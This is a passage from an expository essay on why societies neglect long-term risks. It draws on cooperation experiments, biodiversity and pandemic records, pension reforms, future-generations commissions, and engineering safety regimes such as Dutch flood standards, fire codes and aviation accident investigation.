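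Inertia also affects what people choose. In some German communities where customers got green electricity unless they opted out, more than 90 percent used it, even though it cost more. Those customers may not have cared about the future any more than people elsewhere, so staying with a default is weak evidence of either concern or indifference.

The best evidence that coordination matters comes from *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, 2026). In the study's versions of Hauser's game, each generation's decision was made either by one person or by three people who decided separately and could not communicate. The pool held 60 units and refilled if a generation took no more than 30. In the first generation, 97.8 percent of the 137 people deciding alone left enough for their successors, but only 69.9 percent of the 123 who shared the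 decision kept to their fair share. The researchers estimated that the pool would last 4.7 of the five generations with single decision-makers but only 1.7 with groups of three.

Indifference to successors can't explain that difference, because the successors' position was the same in both versions. Bayle and colleagues think some players cared but expected the others to be greedy, which made their own restraint seem pointless. They also say some players may have told themselves that the others would save the pool, and used this as an excuse to take more.

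People who care about the future can also seem indifferent to it because of uncertainty or need. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may favour near-term problems partly because they prefer results they can be more certain of, which is often reasonable. In *Is humanity doomed because we can't plan for the long term?* (Dunbar, Zebrowski and Olsson, 2020), the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar gives the example of a logger who cuts down the last tree because his family may not otherwise survive until tomorrow. Dunbar treats short-term thinking as part of human nature. Chris Zebrowski, who studies how governments handle emergencies, disagrees and blames the way societies are organised, including election cycles and pressure from shareholders. Under either account, people could care about the future and still fail to act.

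The evidence supports a modest version of the first premise. Most people give some weight to those who come after them, though much less after a few generations, and many will make a small sacrifice if they expect others to do the same. The stronger claim, that people value the distant future as much as the present, is true of only perhaps a fifth to a quarter of people. Almost all of this evidence is from the United States, so extending even the modest version to humanity is partly a guess. If it does hold generally, indifference can't fully explain why societies neglect precautions that would require little sacrifice and protect the next few generations, though it might well explain why they refuse large sacrifices for people living 500 years from now.

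## How societies have acted on long-term concerns, and why

The fairest tests of how societies treat long-term concerns are cases where governments had set themselves a target or received a clear warning, because we can then judge them by a goal they had already acknowledged.

### Biodiversity targets

In 2010, governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, met in Aichi, Japan, and agreed on 20 targets for slowing the loss of species and habitats by 2020. One target was to protect 17 percent of land and inland waters and 10 percent of coastal and marine areas. Another was to end or reform subsidies that harm nature. In 2014, with six years left, an interim review warned that progress was too slow.

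Countries fully met none of the 20 targets. The final assessment, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020), rated six as partially achieved, but achieving just one element of a target was enough for that rating. According to Dialogue Earth, countries achieved seven of the 60 elements and made some progress on 38, while 13 showed no progress or got worse and the outcome for two was unknown.

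Governments had made some progress on the targets. They reported that they were on track to meet 34 percent of their national targets and exceed another 3 percent, according to Down To Earth (2020). Only 11 percent of national targets saw no significant progress, according to Scientific American. UNEP's press release *Nature* (2020) lists successes such as preventing extinctions through conservation work and the recovery of fish stocks in well-managed fisheries. Countries did much less about the causes of the damage. In Brazil and Indonesia, subsidies linked to rainforest destruction were far larger than spending on reforestation, according to Scientific American.

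In 2022 governments replaced the Aichi targets with 23 new ones for 2030. Xinhua's *COP17 faces test of turning biodiversity pledges into action* (2026) reports that a UN review in October 2026 found that national targets were less ambitious than the global ones, and that countries were falling short even of their national targets. Governments had promised to cut harmful incentives, including subsidies, by at least $500 billion a year, but only about 5 percent of countries had set a figure for subsidy cuts. International public funding averaged about $4.4 billion a year from 2020 to 2023, against a goal of $20 billion a year by 2025, though most of that period came before the agreement. Astrid Schomaker, executive secretary of the Convention on Biological Diversity, accepted in a closing statement (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026) that the world was not yet on track.

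Governments chose these targets themselves, learned early that they were behind, and then fell behind on the next set for some of the same reasons. This is fairly strong evidence for the second premise, although missing an ambitious target can still do more good than meeting an easy one.

### Pandemics and natural disasters

Governments had plenty of warning about pandemics before COVID-19. SARS spread in 2003, a new strain of influenza in 2009 and Ebola in West Africa from 2014. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel that the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had set up, warned that the world was not ready for a fast-moving respiratory disease. COVID-19 appeared about three months later.

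Some countries' preparations consisted mainly of written plans, or were for a different disease. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for readiness, but both later had high death rates. Britain had rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016 and found serious weaknesses, but had not fixed many of them by 2020. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Tyler John and William MacAskill, in a chapter of *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), suggest that decision-makers may have assumed COVID-19 would behave like SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, when they could have based forecasts on the new virus's own properties.

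South Korea had learned more from experience. An outbreak of MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, and the government then changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, the country was testing on a large scale within weeks.

The record on pandemic preparedness since COVID-19 is mixed. WHO's member states adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but countries could not sign it until they agreed on an annex about sharing pathogen samples and the benefits of research on them. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that had reached the public within a year of the outbreak. The United States left WHO in January 2026.

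Economists can estimate the cost of neglecting preparation for natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US federal spending with disaster damage, county by county. From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion a year in damage to property and crops. The federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness, which includes flood defences and emergency planning.

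They estimated that when the government spent 1 percent more on preparedness over two presidential terms, damage in the following term fell by 0.105 percent. That sounds tiny, but the damage was far larger than the spending. One percent of preparedness spending over two terms was $6.7 million, and 0.105 percent of the damage in an average term was $49.4 million. Each extra dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage:

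$49.4 million / $6.7 million ≈ 7.37

A flood barrier also keeps working after the first four years, although it wears out and later savings are worth less today. Assuming 4 percent interest and 6 percent wear a year, Healy and Malhotra put the total benefit of a dollar of preparedness at about $15. This is an average for past projects, so the next dollar would achieve less if officials had already picked the most urgent ones. Even so, the return could fall by more than nine-tenths and still cover the cost.

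### Smallpox and pensions

Other long-term efforts have worked. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. WHO's member states committed to eradicating it in 1959, but gave the programme little money until 1967. Health workers then searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign despite the Cold War.

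Smallpox was unusually vulnerable to eradication because it infected no animals, most patients had a visible rash, and one vaccination gave years of protection. Malaria has none of these weaknesses, and WHO abandoned a campaign to eradicate it in 1969, after 14 years. The smallpox campaign also relied on doctors and a technical agency, so it supports the third premise as much as it counts against the second.

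Pension reform is a clearer test of politics because elected leaders have to impose visible costs on their own voters. When a population ages, fewer workers support each pensioner. A government can let contributions rise later, cut future pensions, or charge people more now and build up a fund. Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, calls the last option a policy investment, meaning people pay now to avoid larger losses later.

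In 1998, Canada chose to raise pension contributions early to avoid a larger increase later. Its actuaries had projected that contributions to the Canada Pension Plan would have to rise from 5.6 to 14.2 percent of earnings by 2030. The plan was in no danger of running out of money soon, but the federal and provincial governments agreed to raise the rate to 9.9 percent within six years, cut benefits slightly and invest the surplus. Actuaries have repeatedly found since then that this rate is enough to sustain those benefits.

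The United States made two such investments in Social Security, its public pension scheme. The 1977 reform brought what was then the country's largest peacetime tax increase. The 1983 reform added tax rises and benefit cuts worth more than half a percent of national income a year through 1989. Officials expected the 1983 package to keep the scheme solvent until 2060, but by the early 2020s the scheme's trustees expected the retirement fund's reserves to run out in the early 2030s. Some critics argue that the surpluses let the government borrow more elsewhere, though others dispute this. Even so, the reforms built up reserves that lasted for decades.

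Societies can therefore act on long-term concerns, and sometimes do it well. *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* (Jacobs, 2016) finds that democratic governments vary substantially in how willing they are to make long-term investments. So the second premise is true in many important cases, but not in all.

### What distorts the record

Prevented disasters are easy to overlook because, as Healy and Malhotra point out, nobody can observe what would have happened without the preparation. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and many people decided the danger had been exaggerated. The effect of the repairs is still uncertain, since some countries that did much less also had few failures.

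Another problem is that hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the war had ended, and they judged that outcome more likely than the others did.

In 1976, after a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu, experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some recipients developed a rare nerve disorder. Warnings that don't come true, like this one, are easy to forget. If we remember only the warnings that came true, the officials who ignored them look more foolish than they were.

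Forgotten successes and hindsight make societies look worse than they were. Survival has the opposite effect, because no one would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone. Anyone looking back now would find that no such catastrophe had happened in the past century, whether the chance of one had been one in a thousand or one in three. Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer about those odds from survival alone. Near misses and smaller disasters are more useful evidence, because people survive to record them.

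There is also little evidence that short-sightedness is a modern condition. *The bonfire of the humanities?*, the introduction to *The History Manifesto*, describes the 2013 report of the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations as the most ambitious diagnosis of short-termism up to then. The commission included no historians and took most of its evidence from the previous thirty years. Such evidence can show that governments neglect the future, but not that earlier governments did better.

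### Why preparation wins few votes

*Future Publics* (MacKenzie, 2013) lists four reasons scholars often give for short-sightedness in democracies: short electoral cycles, voters' immediate concerns, powerful groups with short-term interests, and future people's lack of political power. Of these, researchers have tested the role of voters most directly.

Healy and Malhotra studied the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For almost every county, they examined how the vote for the president's party varied with disaster damage, relief spending and preparedness spending in the three years before the election. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so lasting differences between counties could not have produced the result.

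Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, and nationally, it took roughly $27,000 of relief to win one extra vote. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. A president who wanted votes therefore had a reason to spend on relief after a disaster rather than prepare for it, even though preparedness was a much better use of public money.

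Voters seem to have overlooked shared benefits in general, including immediate ones. They rewarded relief payments that went directly to individuals, but not relief that paid for shared needs, such as clearing debris. The word "myopic" in the paper's title suggests a narrower explanation, that voters ignore preparedness because its benefits come later, but projects that started and finished within one presidential term did no better.

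*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges the idea that the public doesn't want to prepare for disasters. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, which mentioned that more spending might mean higher taxes, 69 percent said prevention should come first and 20 percent said relief should. Most respondents who distrusted the government also chose prevention. Prevention stayed ahead after respondents read arguments for both sides, and a second survey in 2023 found similarly strong support.

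Survey respondents give up nothing by stating a preference, and these samples were not random. But Gilens and colleagues also found that state and local ballot measures on disaster prevention were about as likely to pass as other measures. They point out that Healy and Malhotra studied election results without asking voters what they wanted.

The two findings are compatible if voters want prevention but seldom hear about it. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while few people know when an agency has strengthened a levee. Politicians may also misread the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which finds that legislators typically think voters care more about relief than about preparation. If voters do seldom hear about prevention, better publicity could help. Until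 it does, politicians have little to gain at elections from preparing well.

### Uncertain benefits and broken promises

Even a government that wants to prepare faces early costs and uncertain benefits. According to John and MacAskill, elected officials usually plan two to five years ahead, and official estimates of what a law will cost rarely cover more than a decade. A programme may also not work as planned, or future people may need something else.

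In another chapter of *The Long View*, Lord John Bird gives the British welfare state as an example. Its founders were trying to protect later generations from poverty, but Bird thinks they projected trends they poorly understood and didn't address how deeply poverty was entrenched. This is a harsh judgment of a system that includes the National Health Service, but if he is right, the founders needed to predict the future as well as care about it.

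The astronomer Martin Rees suggests in the same book that rapid change has led people to plan less far ahead. Medieval masons worked on cathedrals that would take a century to finish, and they expected their grandchildren to live much as they did. People today expect drastic change from one generation to the next. But surviving cathedrals are a biased sample, since abandoned projects usually left less to admire. Rees also says that governments use uncertainty as an excuse even when they can make fairly confident forecasts, as with population growth.

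Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, notes that even the most far-sighted governments also can't make their successors continue their policies. John and MacAskill explain that voters and influential groups will therefore oppose paying for a long-term benefit from the start if they expect a later government to break the promise or spend the money on something else.

An institution can lose support quickly, as the US Office of Technology Assessment did. Congress set it up in 1972 for advice on new technology, and it produced about 750 studies. According to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. In a 1990 survey, 91 percent of congressional staff considered its reports useful or very useful, but Congress closed the office in 1995.

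Organised groups can also block policies that would cost them money. Xinhua reports that some countries blamed vested interests for slow progress on harmful subsidies. Farmers or fishing companies lose money as soon as a subsidy ends, while the benefits arrive slowly and are spread across everyone. The losers therefore have more reason to organise than the people who would gain.

### When governments accept the cost

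Jacobs argues, however, that organised groups can be among the few forces pushing a government to look ahead. Ordinary voters give little thought to what a pension scheme will look like in 30 years, but employers' federations and trade unions study it closely because their members will have to live with it. These groups usually try first to make someone else pay, and accept an investment when they can't.

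Britain's pension reform of 1986 is his main example. Margaret Thatcher's government proposed to phase out the state's earnings-related pension and require everyone to save in a private scheme. Employers who already ran pension schemes would have immediately paid an extra 3 percent of earnings in payroll tax. The change would have cost the treasury about £1 billion in its first year, but was expected to save £26 billion a year by 2033, at 1985 prices.

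Employers stood to gain from the investment in the long run, because without reform the contributions they shared with workers were expected to rise from 2 percent of earnings in 1991 to 10.6 percent in 2033. But cutting the pensions of people who would retire decades later was cheaper for them. Thatcher had a huge majority and could ignore the trade unions and welfare groups that objected. Under pressure from employers, the cabinet dropped most of the investment and chose deep cuts that would not take full effect until 2010.

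American and Canadian leaders also faced groups that wanted to pass on the cost, but power was more widely shared, so each side could stop the other. In 1977, business wanted gradual cuts to Social Security benefits, while President Carter wanted to use general tax revenue and raise more from employers and high earners. Neither side could get its plan through Congress. Both feared what would happen if the program ran out of money, so they accepted an immediate rise in payroll tax that neither had wanted.

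In Canada, Ontario and Quebec could each veto changes to the pension plan. Ontario's government had close ties to business and favoured benefit cuts, while Quebec's had ties to labour and preferred to raise contributions gradually. Because neither could impose its plan on the other, they agreed on the investment.

This is surprising because political scientists usually expect painful reforms to be harder when many people can veto them. Jacobs argues that vetoes can also stop a powerful group from shifting its problem onto a weaker one. Short-term funding crises alone don't seem to explain the difference from Britain. They preceded the US reforms, but Canada had no such crisis.

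Jacobs developed the argument in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), which also covers Germany. As Boston summarises the book, governments are most likely to invest in the future when three conditions hold:

- Leaders are fairly safe from punishment at the next election.
- Political elites broadly agree that the policy will bring long-term benefits and is unlikely to fail.
- The options open to well-organised groups make the investment attractive enough to them.

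A divided opposition can make a government electorally safe, as in Canada, and so can a crisis that voters recognise, as in the United States. Thatcher's government was also safe, but safety only left it free to choose, and employers had an easier alternative.

Jacobs's evidence is narrow for a general theory, since it covers only four countries and one kind of policy. Pensions are also mostly about money, which governments can easily move from one group to another. But his account helps explain why biodiversity has fared worse. He accepts that his argument doesn't apply to long-term problems that leave well-organised groups unharmed. Pensioners and employers have powerful organisations, whereas the people who will lose most from extinctions are widely scattered or not yet born.

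### Bodies that speak for future generations

Several countries have tried to give future generations a representative. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, led by a former judge, Shlomo Shoham. The commission could demand information from public bodies and give its opinion on bills in many policy areas. It had no veto, but the Knesset had to allow it time to prepare an opinion, so it could threaten to delay a bill. Some Knesset members came to resent the cost and the interference. The Knesset appointed no successor when Shoham's term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post.

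In 2008, Hungary's parliament elected an environmental lawyer, Sándor Fülöp, as its ombudsman for future generations. Fülöp could investigate complaints, obtain documents and challenge decisions that threatened the environment. In 2012, under a new constitution, the government merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office. A deputy in that office still works on behalf of future generations, but with less independence.

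John and MacAskill conclude from these two cases that bodies with a veto or similarly decisive powers are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle. The evidence is thin, because neither commissioner could veto a law and Hungary's government was restructuring many independent institutions at the time. Still, watchdogs have the same basic problem as other long-term policies, because the parliament that creates one can also remove it if it becomes inconvenient.

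Finland's Committee for the Future has lasted much longer. Parliament set it up in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are serving politicians. Once per electoral term, the government presents a report on long-term issues and the committee prepares parliament's reply. The committee rarely deals with legislation and can't block a policy, which is probably one reason it has survived. Its influence is hard to measure because it mainly produces reports and discussions.

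Wales has gone further with a law, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to set objectives that serve seven national goals and to take account of long-term needs. A commissioner advises these bodies and reviews their work. The bodies must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations but can reject them if they give reasons.

The best-known test came in 2019, when the Welsh government cancelled a new motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, so the Act may not have been decisive. In a 2025 review, the Auditor General for Wales found that the Act was making a difference but had not yet brought about the intended change across the whole public sector. This result is better than Israel's or Hungary's, but modest for a law that had been in force for nine years.

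John and MacAskill propose three reforms that they think governments could adopt immediately:

- **Research institutes inside government** would publish regular reports on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies, and would choose their own subjects.
- **Futures assemblies** of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens would serve for about two years, with high pay, and advise the government on behalf of future generations.
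- **Posterity impact statements** would set out the long-term effects of proposed laws. Some versions would also make legislators pay for insurance against the damage they expect.

The research institutes would mainly reduce uncertainty, though the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment shows that an institute can be closed even if its advice is useful. John and MacAskill support the assemblies by citing Ireland, where a citizens' assembly set up in 2016 led to a referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. This is good evidence that randomly chosen citizens can influence a parliament, but weaker evidence that they would put distant generations first, because abortion law affects people now. Bird introduced a bill in the House of Lords that would have required British public bodies to assess effects at least 25 years ahead, but it did not become law.

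John and MacAskill's fourth, much more radical proposal is a second house of parliament that would represent only future generations. No bill could pass without its consent. Its members would be chosen at random, with some drawn from experts. Decades later, their pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out, perhaps as judged by the members then serving. John and MacAskill call the idea speculative and expect it to need a more future-minded culture than any country now has.

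On Jacobs's account, such a house might do some good just by blocking the easiest option. In Britain in 1986, it could have stopped employers from passing their costs on to people who would retire in the next century. But another veto could also prevent any reform, particularly if leaders feared the next election.

### The objection from democratic accountability

The main objection to such strong bodies is that nobody can hold them to account. People in 2100 can't dismiss a commissioner who misunderstands what they need, the way voters can dismiss a member of parliament who represents them badly. The commissioner's view of their interests may be a political opinion that others reasonably reject. For example, one person may oppose nuclear power because it leaves waste to later generations, while another supports it because it helps limit climate change. Giving either of them a veto would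 settle a present disagreement on behalf of future people, who can't be consulted.

Defenders of a chamber for the future can reply that elected politicians already make decisions for people who had no vote. Boston quotes a 2012 speech to the UN General Assembly in which Japan's prime minister, Yoshihiko Noda, said that parliamentary democracy gives "no guarantees" of properly representing future generations. Democracies also give considerable power to unelected judges and central bankers. But judges apply laws that a parliament can usually change, and many central banks pursue a target that others set for them. A chamber for the future would have a much vaguer task and could block the people who might otherwise correct it.

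This objection is much weaker against advisory bodies. Finland's committee consists of elected politicians, and Welsh public bodies can reject their commissioner's advice if they explain why. Voters can then judge the explanation, but they can also ignore it, as they often ignore disaster preparedness.

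## How engineering institutions manage hazards that outlast their makers

The bodies that manage the main Dutch flood defences must report on their condition at least once every twelve years, even when voters aren't paying attention. Much of engineering works this way. A standard specifies how safe a structure should be, and someone's job includes checking that the structure meets it. Inspectors do these checks whether or not they care about later generations.

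### Turning concern into routine

No structure is perfectly safe, so engineers decide how often one may fail, then add a safety margin to cover what they can't calculate. American rules, for example, require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load its designers expect in service. Building and aviation codes make such figures legally binding, and inspectors look for wear that would use up the margin.

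Professional liability gives engineers a personal reason to take care. In 1981 two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. A late change to the hanging rods had doubled the load on a connection that was already too weak to meet the building code. The steel fabricator had proposed the change, but Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design.

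This kind of threat stops working when the engineer retires or dies, so long-lived structures need an owner that lasts as long as they do. As *New flood safety standards and legal considerations* explains, a Dutch water authority may have to pay for the damage from a dike breach unless it can prove that it met the standards or qualifies for a legal exception. Flood victims could seek this compensation long after the dike's designers had died.

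### The Dutch flood standards

In 1953 a storm surge flooded about 2,000 square kilometres of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Until then, according to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017), the Dutch had raised their dikes to suit the highest water level recorded locally. The Delta Commission, which the government set up after the disaster, instead considered how likely different water levels were and weighed the cost of stronger dikes against the damage they would prevent. In the west, where a flood would do the most harm, it wanted defences to withstand a water level with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year.

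A "1-in-10,000-year flood" can happen next winter, and can happen again the winter after. If p is the chance in one year, the chance of at least one such flood in n years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A defence built to the Delta Commission's strictest standard, a 1-in-10,000-year flood, has about a 1 percent chance (1 − 0.9999^100) of facing a larger flood at least once in a century. For a defence built to withstand a 1-in-100-year flood, the chance is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100).

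| Yearly chance that water exceeds the design level | Chance over 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% |

The calculation treats each year as independent and assumes the yearly chance stays the same. Sea-level rise undermines the second assumption. If the sea rose enough to make the design level ten times as likely, an unchanged dike in the bottom row would belong in the middle row.

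Nobody has observed enough storms to measure a 1-in-10,000 chance directly. Dutch records of water levels cover perhaps a hundred years, so engineers have to extrapolate far beyond them. They treat the resulting probability as a judgment based on what they know, so it can change even when the structure doesn't. For example, engineers lower their estimate of the chance that a new dam will fail once it has held back a full reservoir for the first time.

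The old standards also left out much of what makes a dike fail. They specified a water level, but a dike can breach below that level if the soil under it is weak, or survive above it. Since January 2017 the law has limited the probability of a flood, taking account of both the water and the strength of the defence. The new standards originally covered 234 stretches of dike, dune and dam, with limits ranging from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,000 a year. They moved into the Environment Act in 2024, according to the Delta Programme, the national programme for flood protection and fresh water.

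Every standard has to give people behind the defences the same basic protection, a chance of dying in a flood of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. A simplified version of the calculation is

yearly chance of a flood × share of people who fail to leave × share of those who die ≤ 1/100,000

Suppose a flood would kill 1 percent of the people still in an area. If nobody could leave in time, the highest acceptable chance of a flood would be 1 in 1,000 a year. If nine in ten could reach safety, it would be 1 in 100 a year. The government can set a stricter limit where a flood would kill many people at once or do great economic damage. The network gives the Borssele nuclear power plant as an example of where a stricter limit could be justified.

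The government has to review the standards every twelve years, and the first review led it to propose relaxing some of them. *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026), a letter from the infrastructure minister to parliament, proposes changing the limit for two stretches on the island of Schiermonnikoog from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Earlier calculations for the islands had assumed too few people could get to safety. The minister says everyone would keep the basic level of protection. Revising a standard when better evidence arrives is good engineering, but a government facing rising costs has a reason to prefer evidence that saves money, so it matters that the water authorities accept the method.

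Meeting the standards is proving difficult. All the main defences must comply by 2050, and about 1,400 kilometres of dike need strengthening. After ten years of the programme, 230 kilometres meet the standard. The programme has averaged 23 kilometres a year and would need to average about 49 from now on to finish on time.

### What sea-level rise changes

Dutch engineers are fairly confident they can keep the sea out for a long time. *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026), a report on six years of research, concludes that the present approach to flood protection is technically workable up to at least 3 metres of sea-level rise, given enough space, sand, clay, money and skilled labour. With a rise of 1 metre, 60 percent of the main defences, more than 2,100 kilometres, would have to be higher and wider than in 2050. The great storm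 surge barriers near Rotterdam and in the Eastern Scheldt will need replacing between 2070 and 2100, mainly because they will have reached the end of their working lives.

Yet the six-yearly review of the whole water programme, summarised in Deltaprogramma (2026), concluded that the country cannot continue on its present course. The two findings are compatible because flooding is only one of the problems. Dikes don't supply fresh water in a drought, and as the sea rises, salt water pushes further up the rivers and seeps into ditches behind the dikes. Co Verdaas, who heads the programme, wants to raise spending on water from about 1 percent of national income to at least 2 percent, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). Some farmers may have to grow different crops, and households can expect their cellars to flood more often.

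Verdaas also blames past success. Dutch Water Sector quotes him telling CNN that the Dutch relied so completely on their long tradition of water engineering that they lost sight of the danger. If he is right, people who are protected by a routine they don't have to think about may stop supporting it when it becomes more expensive.

### Fire codes

Fire safety relies on changing the surroundings, since people can't make fire itself harmless. Nielsen (2026) points out in *Which Future?* that nobody tries to solve the problem by putting guardrails on matches. Societies use less flammable materials, install alarms and enforce building codes, so a careless or malicious person with a match usually does limited damage.

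Many of these rules came from disasters. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 garment workers, some of them trapped behind a locked door. New York then passed laws on exits, alarms, sprinklers and fire drills. In 1913 the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model codes that many American states and cities adopt, began studying how people escape from buildings. It estimates that fires killed about 6,500 American civilians in 1980 and about 3,700 in 2023, although the population had grown by almost half. Codes, cheap smoke alarms and a fall in smoking all contributed to the decline.

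This protection is expensive. Nielsen writes that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. That figure may be slightly too high for protection alone, because a study for the association estimated the total cost of fire that year at about $329 billion, including $55 billion in losses. The remaining $273 billion was still about 1.6 percent of national income, far more than the country spends preparing for most other hazards.

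Codes also depend on honest testing. Britain had building regulations, inspectors and professional engineers, but they did not prevent the installation of combustible cladding on Grenfell Tower in London. In 2017 a fire spread up the cladding and killed 72 people. A public inquiry found that manufacturers had misled customers about how their products performed in fire tests, and that the government had failed to act on what it knew about such materials.

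### Learning from air accidents

Commercial aviation has the best-documented safety improvement of any dangerous technology. MIT News reports that one passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, and one per 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. The risk fell 39-fold, roughly halving each decade.

Better engines and navigation account for some of this, but airlines and regulators also built unusually good ways of learning from mistakes. An international agreement requires states to investigate serious accidents to prevent future ones, separately from any effort to assign blame. Investigators recover the flight recorders, reconstruct what happened and recommend changes that can apply to every aircraft of the same type.

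Engineering institutions also learned to study accidents that almost happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the United States set up a national system for confidential reports of such incidents and had NASA run it, so that pilots wouldn't have to confess to the agency that could punish them.

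IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, and 394 people on board died, compared with an average of 198 a year from 2021 to 2025. Two crashes caused more than three-quarters of the deaths, so a single bad year is weak evidence of a trend. From 2021 to 2025 there was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

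The learning is uneven, however. States completed only 63 percent of the reports they owed on accidents from 2019 to 2023. In Africa, which has the highest accident rate, the figure was 19 percent. Regulators in wealthy countries can fail too. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed less than five months later, bringing the death toll to 346.

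### Keeping a promise for generations

An airline finds out within hours if a flight has failed, but an organisation that looks after a hazard for centuries, such as the operator of a nuclear waste repository, may not find out about a failure in the lifetime of anyone who works there. Todd La Porte and Ann Keller considered what such an organisation would need in *Assuring Institutional Constancy* (1996). They define institutional constancy as an organisation's ability to stay faithful to an agreement, and to keep achieving what it promised, long after the people who made the agreement have gone.

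They think this takes both lasting political will and the practical means to act on it:

- The organisation formally commits itself to the original agreement, its leaders keep repeating the commitment, and its culture passes it on to new staff.
- Regulators and citizens' groups outside the organisation keep up the pressure.
- The organisation has the skills and money to do the work, and rewards staff for doing it.
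- Older workers and managers pass on what they know to the next generation.
- Analysts study how present decisions will affect the future.
- Staff can detect early signs of failure, and have guaranteed resources to put things right.

The public has good reasons to doubt that any organisation will manage all this. People who accept a promise about the year 2300 won't live to see whether it is kept. Managers can save money now by cutting training or maintenance, and the damage may appear only after they have left. A poor record makes such promises even harder to believe. The US Department of Energy had inherited weapons sites whose operators had kept releases of radioactive material secret, and La Porte had chaired a government task force on public trust in how the department handled radioactive waste.

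Dutch water authorities meet several of the conditions. They date from the late Middle Ages, have elected boards and collect their own taxes. When a main dike needs strengthening, central government pays half the cost, all the water authorities together pay 40 percent and the authority that manages the dike pays the remaining 10 percent. Each authority therefore has a financial interest in the others doing their work sensibly, and none depends entirely on one year's national budget.

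But the age of these institutions didn't prevent the flood disaster of 1953. Johan van Veen, an engineer at the national public works agency, had warned for years that dikes in the southwest were too low, but the government had other priorities before and after the war. The institutions had kept their commitment to maintain the dikes but hadn't kept up with the danger. La Porte and Keller's last two conditions, studying the future and responding to early signs of failure, were the most clearly missing.

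### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in certain systems even an excellent organisation can't prevent serious accidents. He started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed, because the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Other instruments led the operators to think the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

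Perrow thought two features made such accidents inevitable in the long run. One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect one another in ways the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see. The other is tight coupling, where one event leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack to intervene. When a system has both, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody planned for. "Normal" here means built into the system, though such accidents may still be rare.

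Obvious remedies such as extra safety devices can make matters worse, because they add parts that can interact. The misleading light at Three Mile Island was meant to help. It is also hard to decide who should be in charge, because complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled ones need everyone to follow central instructions without delay. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both, and concluded that the world should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

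His theory gives less reason to worry about an ordinary dike, which is fairly simple. It applies better to the storm surge barrier near Rotterdam, which closes under computer control. Its designers intended it to fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts to close. Later analysis found that the chance of failure was much higher. After improvements, the Dutch authorities now use a figure of 1 in 100.

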